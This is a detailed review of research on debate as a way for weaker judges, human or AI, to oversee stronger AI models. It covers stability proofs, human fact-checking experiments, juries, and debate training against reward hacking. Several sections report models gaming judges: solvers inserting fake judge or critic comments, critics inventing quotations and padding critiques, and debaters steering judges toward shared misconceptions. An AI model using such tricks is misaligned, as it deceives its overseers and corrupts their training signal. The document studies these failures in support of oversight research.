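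In the argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true without knowing where the flaw is. Whichever step the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can defend the truth this way against any dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power.

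But a dishonest estimator can treat a sound argument in the same way. Doubting each of 100 correct steps by one percentage point is enough to suggest that there is certainly a mistake somewhere, yet the prover can never show that any single probability is far off. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only with an argument that is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the individual steps can't add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

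P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρε,

where ρ is a small number. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100.

Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 40 of 60 do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If the estimator spreads this doubt evenly, it assigns each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An honest prover can pick any of these studies and show that the estimator is off by 25 percentage points.

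The protocol rejects all unstable arguments, whether true or false. This prevents dishonest provers from winning, but it also means a sound argument can't be trusted if it depends on every step. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling those separately by requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but that wouldn't help with a long physics explanation in ordinary words.

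The proof also shows only that honesty is rewarded on average, and doesn't guarantee that every verdict is right. The upper bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per round, so each round can contain only a few claims. In an online discussion, Irving wrote that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, since they need access to the same rules of thumb. The final human judgment also has to be reliable. Three researchers who joined later found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

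### What remains untested with people

In the research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers to try the protocol with human participants and to measure how much small changes in people's inputs affect the results, since nobody knows how often real arguments are stable. Cross-examination also needs testing, because later human experiments such as Michael and colleagues' did not use it.

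Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover and estimator on QuALITY questions, with stronger models replacing the human judge. The models didn't learn either role reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often divided claims into unrelated ones. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their result is therefore little evidence of how capable debaters would do, and it provides no evidence about human judges.

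Code would be a natural subject for human experiments because a simple fact can settle some long disputes about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate that starts with a whole program and narrows to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which a judge can check without understanding the program.

In 2024, researchers at New York University ran two pilots with five non-programmers as judges. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, in which the judge heard from only one adviser. Judges had to choose the correct output of a short program and could search the web. GPT-4 Turbo argued in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, which used harder questions. The researchers gave up because the models argued too badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made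 too many mistakes on both sides of hard ones. Judges did so well even in consultancies that the pilots couldn't show whether an opponent helps. The problem was how poorly 2024 models argued for wrong answers, so the pilots aren't evidence against debate.

No full debate experiment with human judges on mathematics, science or code seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Palod and colleagues' experiment with entrance-exam problems, but its arguments were short and neither side could reply. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used a related design in which people judged criticisms of AI answers, and criticisms of those criticisms, rather than arguments for two competing answers. Recent debate studies on mathematics and code, such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used AI judges.

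A new human experiment would need to record more than who won, since an honest debater can win by pointing to a mistake that isn't there. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long solutions to difficult problems, some correct and some with marked errors. An experimenter could use these to check whether the honest debater found the real error and whether the judge understood it. To study obfuscated arguments, the experimenter would also need errors that the debaters can't find.

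## Debates on claims about which judges already have a view

In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that people might rate an argument by whether they already agreed with its conclusion. Experiments with short stories can't test this, because judges have no opinion about a story they haven't read. Two later experiments recorded what each judge thought the answer was before reading any argument. In both, judges were more accurate after AI debates than after advice from a single AI. The AI adviser corrected mistaken judges about as often as the debates did, but it also talked many more judges out of correct answers.

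### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the US about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Each session covered one of 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge said whether the claim was true, gave a confidence rating, went through three rounds with GPT-4o and answered again. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Judges could question the models in both formats but couldn't open the sources the models cited. The researchers had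 supplied those sources, including misinformation pages for the false side.

The table shows accuracy before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points with debate and fell by 1.3 with the adviser. Judges were 10 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies (*p* < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. The paper's text gives *p* = 0.2 for the sceptical judges, but a chart caption gives *p* < 0.01. The text is probably right, because a difference of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance with only about 220 sessions in each format.

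Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges, although these figures seem to suggest that it works better for people with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in how the format affected the two groups (*p* = 0.13). The groups differed mainly in how they responded to the adviser. When it argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a chatbot.

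The two groups were about equally accurate to begin with, so people's general views did little to predict who would get a claim wrong. Many claims were unrelated to what divided the groups. For example, a vaccine sceptic has no particular reason to misjudge the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with unusual general views, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can correct a false belief about the claim itself.

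Judges were less likely to switch to the right answer after a debate if they started out confident in a wrong one. Of those who began with less than 40% confidence in a wrong answer, 61.5% switched, compared with 33.3% of those who began at least 70% confident. With the adviser, 41.9% of judges this confident in a wrong answer switched, although the difference between the formats could be due to chance.

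The order of the sessions probably favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, which could explain some of debate's 10-point advantage. They didn't know much more about COVID-19, since their initial answers were only 1.8 points more accurate than those in the consultancies.

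Debate also improved the judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consulting the adviser, the judges scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

### Little-known technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues used topics on which people held weaker beliefs. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after exclusions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things.

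Participants first chose between two general statements, such as one saying that humans have developed supersonic aircraft and one saying that they haven't. This split them roughly evenly into people with correct and incorrect general views. They then answered a more specific question. In the aircraft example, the correct answer is that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The incorrect answer is that the US only funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

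Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific question, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each debater had to argue from the general view that matched its answer. In the published example, the debater with the incorrect answer therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. In the first round, one debater says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".

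Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. At least one is debatable. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. Each person took part in only one session, unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, so nobody could improve with practice.

| Format and general view | People | Correct before | Correct after |
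|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Correct view | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Incorrect view | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Single adviser, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Correct view | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Incorrect view | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall improvement with debate was significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .028). The small decline with the adviser was not significant, nor was the change in any of the four smaller groups. People who started with an incorrect general view gained the most from debate, but they were still wrong more often than right.

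### Was debate better than the adviser?

A significant improvement in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues don't directly test debate against the adviser for human judges. The judges' final accuracies in the two conditions, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by about 9 points, with a 95% range of roughly −6 to +24. With 92 people, 57.6% isn't significantly better than chance either.

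The debate group also started lower, at 41.3%, which is below chance, while the adviser group started at 51.3%. Much of that gap came from people with an incorrect general view, who started at 20.0% in the debate group and 37.5% in the adviser group. A group that starts below 50% has more room to improve, and it would rise towards 50% even if everyone ignored the arguments and guessed again.

Guessing can't explain the whole improvement, though. If people had simply guessed again, those who were right at first would have changed their answers about as often as those who were wrong. In fact, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who were right.

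A fairer comparison separates people who started out right from people who started out wrong. The next table does this for both experiments, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment and format | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 46% | 31% |
| Technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
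| Technology, single adviser | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, the adviser corrected mistakes at least as often as debate did. Debate's advantage came entirely from people who were already right, fewer of whom changed to a wrong answer. If half the people in each technology group had been right at first, these rates would have led to a final accuracy of 62% with debate and 49% with the adviser. That gap is only just statistically significant, and would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

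This pattern makes sense because a judge who starts out right and gets a dishonest adviser hears only reasons to change their mind. Debate helped by protecting judges from dishonest advisers, as it did in Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters.

The comparison therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 83.9% of the time when the adviser defended the correct answer and 37.4% when it defended the incorrect one. If an adviser is right on a share *p* of claims and judges respond in the same way, it matches debate when

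0.839*p* + 0.374(1 − *p*) = 0.701,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.70. An adviser that is right more often than that would leave people more accurate than debate did.

The formats in the technology experiment also differed in other ways. The adviser could write only 100 words per turn, the same as each debater, so people read up to 600 words of argument in a debate and 300 in a consultancy. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had given the lone adviser a higher word limit to avoid this. People could question the adviser, while those in the debate group only read a finished transcript. The researchers ran the formats as separate experiments and paid an average of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, which may have affected who took part and how careful they were.

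*Argumentative Experience* (Li Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate debates on contested issues between several invented people with different views, and tracked participants' eye movements. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but gave some protection to people with a strong tendency towards bias. Contested issues often have no agreed answer, so we can't tell from a change of belief whether people became more accurate.

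### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues tested whether what people learn from a debate helps them answer other questions on the same topic. They had another 89 people answer one question, read a debate about it and then answer a different, related question. In their example, someone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better when asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

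These people got 58.4% of the second questions right, almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. This is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% isn't significantly above chance either. The true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. Nobody answered the second question before the debate, so starting accuracy on it is unknown.

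The debates may also have made this test too easy. Each debater had to argue from a general view of the topic, so the transcripts covered more than the specific question. A reader who has just learned that Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 has most of what they need to answer the question about the crash. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that the reader has become better at judging unfamiliar claims.

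### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A supervisor could ignore verdicts that judges aren't sure about. After debates, people in the technology experiments were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

With a 75% threshold, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time in static debates, but they had training and could rely on verified quotes. The technology debates had no source text, so a confident debater could state a false date or invent a policy, and the reader could not check it. Even readers who were at least 85% confident were wrong a quarter of the time.

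People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy when they have heard only one side. The adviser raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did (58% to 68%), without making people more accurate. Carro and colleagues don't report the results of applying the same thresholds to verdicts from consultancies.

### Juries

Asking several people to judge the same debate should cancel out some of their mistakes. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

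3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.6 this is 0.648, so voting helps. For *p* = 0.4 it is 0.352, so voting makes things worse.

The formula fails if judges share misconceptions. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a common belief misleads them. A single judge gets 66.7% of all questions right, and a majority of three gets 68.3%. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, the majority would get 74.1%. A larger jury would do worse on the misleading questions.

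People's mistakes in judging debates seem to be partly systematic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. When a debate narrows to one disputed claim per round, as in the physics experiments, a debater who knew the judges' misconceptions could steer the debate towards them. They propose that juries could offset the errors if their members differ enough not to share them.

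Carro and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They took 216 people who had judged debates alone, put them into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The people never met or saw each other's answers.

| Voting rule | Groups correct before debate | Groups correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

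Both improvements were significant (*p* = .028), and 65.3% was the highest accuracy for any format with human judges. But voting itself contributed little, since single judges in these experiments were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. A simple majority added about one point to that, and weighted votes added about four. Weighting votes by confidence moved a net two of the 72 groups to the correct answer.

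The 19.4-point improvement looks larger than the improvement for single judges because voting magnifies changes near 50%. In that range, the formula turns each point of individual improvement into about 1.5 points for a group of three. The people in these groups improved by 13 points individually, which would give a group improvement of about 19.5 points.

If judges who are each right 61.3% of the time made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right 66.7% of the time. The actual figure of 62.5% is lower, as we would expect if judges shared misconceptions, but 72 groups are too few to rule out chance.

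A group's make-up mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority vote was correct in 83.3% of groups where most members had started with a correct general view, and in 41.7% of the others. For single judges in the main debate experiment, the corresponding figures were 70.2% and 44.4%, so voting seems to have widened the gap. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which kind of group they have. Mixing people with different views avoids groups where everyone shares a mistake, but the majority can still be wrong.

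Discussion, like the lone adviser, made people more confident without making them reliably more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, without being told who or what they were talking to. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence again rose by about 5 points.

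Debate was less useful to AI judges in the same study. When the judges weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that just missed statistical significance), and none of three small open models improved. Groups of seven AI judges were no more accurate than groups of three. Discussion helped groups of seven that combined different models, while groups of copies of one model tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right.

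None of these experiments tested the kind of attack that Voudouris and colleagues worry about. The debaters argued for answers that the researchers had assigned, had no information about the judges' beliefs and couldn't choose which claims to dispute. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how juries perform on average, not how they would perform against a debater looking for questions that juries get wrong.

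## AI models as judges of argument pairs, and verdicts used for training

Many recent debate experiments use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. The judge is usually weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person supervising a more capable system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares several formats on nine tasks, using about 5 million model calls.

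Researchers also want to use the verdicts in training. A model in training attempts huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt needs a score. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team points out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for a person to read quickly. The team expects developers to have current models judge the next generation, while people write the debate rules and audit the results. In that case, experiments with model judges test the method directly, because the model is no longer a substitute for a person.

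Studies with model judges are weaker evidence about how people judge than studies with human judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right more often than their model judge, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* debate helped people more consistently than it helped models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* warns that a model is an especially doubtful substitute for a human judge on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs matter. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models' ratings of debate speeches agreed with people's ratings as well as people agreed with each other. But a small model, Qwen-7B, matched people's ratings better than the much stronger GPT-4o did, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more human-like judge.

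In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a truthful lone adviser helped model judges more than a debate did, but a dishonest one also misled them more. People responded to lone advisers in much the same way.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue over questions from nine tasks. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read the source text. In five others, on subjects such as school maths, logic and difficult science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task combined text and images.

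Across the tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with a randomly assigned adviser. Kenton and colleagues consider that baseline easy to beat, so they also had each judge answer alone. When the source text was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than alone. All four did best when they could read the text themselves.

When nothing was hidden, debate made little difference. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

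The researchers read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other twelve were about questions that invite common misconceptions, and half of those questions were ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models are poor judges of debates partly because companies train them to answer questions directly. If so, these results may underestimate how much debate would help people.

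They also tested a version of Roger's proposal that the adviser should choose its own side, by keeping only the sessions in which the adviser had defended the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. Judges agreed with the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

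When a second copy of the model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. Overall, they were no more accurate than with the lone adviser, and they were less accurate on the hidden-text tasks. People showed the same trade-off in the fact-checking experiments. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage in using the opposing argument for training, because a judge who accepts whatever the adviser believes will reward the adviser's mistakes.

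### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and the two discuss the solution. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends the solution without a critic. Neither model has to argue against its own assessment, so the proposer in the comparison condition is not wrong half the time by design.

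The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The table shows how often each judge classified solutions correctly, calculated from the published error rates. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself, with the figure for a lone adviser first and the figure with a critic second.

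| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Lone adviser | With critic | Critic's own accuracy | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% | 99% → 98% |
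| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 67% → 53% |

Debate significantly improved on the lone adviser for the first three pairings and made no clear difference for the last two. In the first three, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge who saw only the solution. In the last two, the critic was about as accurate as that judge or slightly worse, so its opinion could add little. A critic's greater accuracy also doesn't help a judge who doesn't examine its argument, and the judges in the last two pairings checked solutions less often when there was a critic, tending to summarise what it had written instead.

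In one example from the larger Qwen pairing, a critic helped the judge reject a wrong program. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of points. Each point counts itself and every point below it, and these counts must add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program would also accept totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge tried only the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic explained what the minimum should be, the judge recalculated it, built a new test case and rejected the program.

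In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic found a real error and the judge ignored it. The program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named this input, though it got the program's output wrong. The judge wrote out a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### How strong is the evidence for these conditions?

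There were only five pairings, and in the two that failed, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge also checked less, so the comparison can't show which problem mattered more. The best evidence that the critic's advantage matters comes from a further test with the larger Qwen pairing, in which the researchers replaced the judge with the model that wrote the arguments.

The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378. With the stronger judge, the score when the judge saw only the solution rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage over the lone adviser shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. The critic helped less because the stronger judge could find more of the errors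 on its own.

The evidence that judges must check the critic's argument is weaker. Claude Opus labelled which verdicts involved checking, and no person verified the labels. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also admit that the judges may often have been "rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that difference is because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But a judge can write out a careful check and still reach whatever verdict the critic argued for.

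In the post's maths results, the gpt-oss pairing did gain from debate, with its judge 5 points more accurate than with a lone adviser. But the judge's macro-F1 with debate was 0.746, about the same as the 0.750 it scored when it saw only the solution. The critic had only undone the harm caused by the lone adviser's one-sided defence, much as argument pairs did for people in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

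For the pairings that gained, continuing the discussion after the critic's first statement made no clear difference. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter format with one solution, one critique and one verdict. A commenter on the post objected that this is closer to a grading tool than to debate, since the critic can agree with the solution. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial.

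If people respond in the same way, a critic will help them only when it spots wrong answers better than they do. The later reading experiments guaranteed this advantage by withholding the story from the judges, whereas Parrish and colleagues let their judges open it.

### Training a model to survive criticism

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, uses verdicts to train the debaters. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model attempts a task, another judges the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

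The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which critiqued the solution within a limit of 50 to 150 words. Some experiments added a rebuttal by the solver. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, before any penalties for breaking the format or length rules.

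In the baseline, rewards kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers think it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse. Without correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

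To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones, its MCC is 0.52. If the solver then learns to be more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct and 25 incorrect solutions, the judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 73%, but its MCC falls to 0.25. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

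The baseline solver learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the solver did not learn the impersonation trick, but it still skipped steps.

Slower training may account for some of the added stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, which could delay reward hacking even if the critiques were useless. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, but the analysis overstates the statistical confidence in that peak by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

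### Critics learn to exploit the judge too

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented the collapse but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

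Even with limits, the critic often used bold type, capital letters and quibbles about a problem's wording. Late in training it rarely conceded, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. With this weakened judge, a rebuttal helped keep the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

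In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As with gpt-oss and the logic debates in 2024, a critic that can find an error may still fail to convince the judge.

It is unclear how much the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques barely improved accuracy further. In preliminary tests, the Google DeepMind team found that critics that weren't trained alongside the solver gave no improvement over the baseline. The results may differ because selecting from a fixed set optimizes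 the solver too little to reveal an untrained critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 problems.

### One answer under attack

In the Google DeepMind format, the critic attacks the solver's answer without having to defend another one, so the judge doesn't see an argument pair. When the solver is wrong, the judge can reach the right verdict without learning the correct answer, and even for a bad reason. When the solver is right, the critic has no truthful case to make but still gets more reward for making the judge doubt the answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is closer to the original design, because it trained models to defend assigned answers to QuALITY questions. This made the model judge more accurate, while training a lone adviser did not.

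The critic also has a different purpose, because the Google DeepMind team would use its critiques only for training and give users only the solver's first response. Users would therefore still see one answer with an explanation supporting it. The team didn't test whether this training makes such explanations easier for people to judge.
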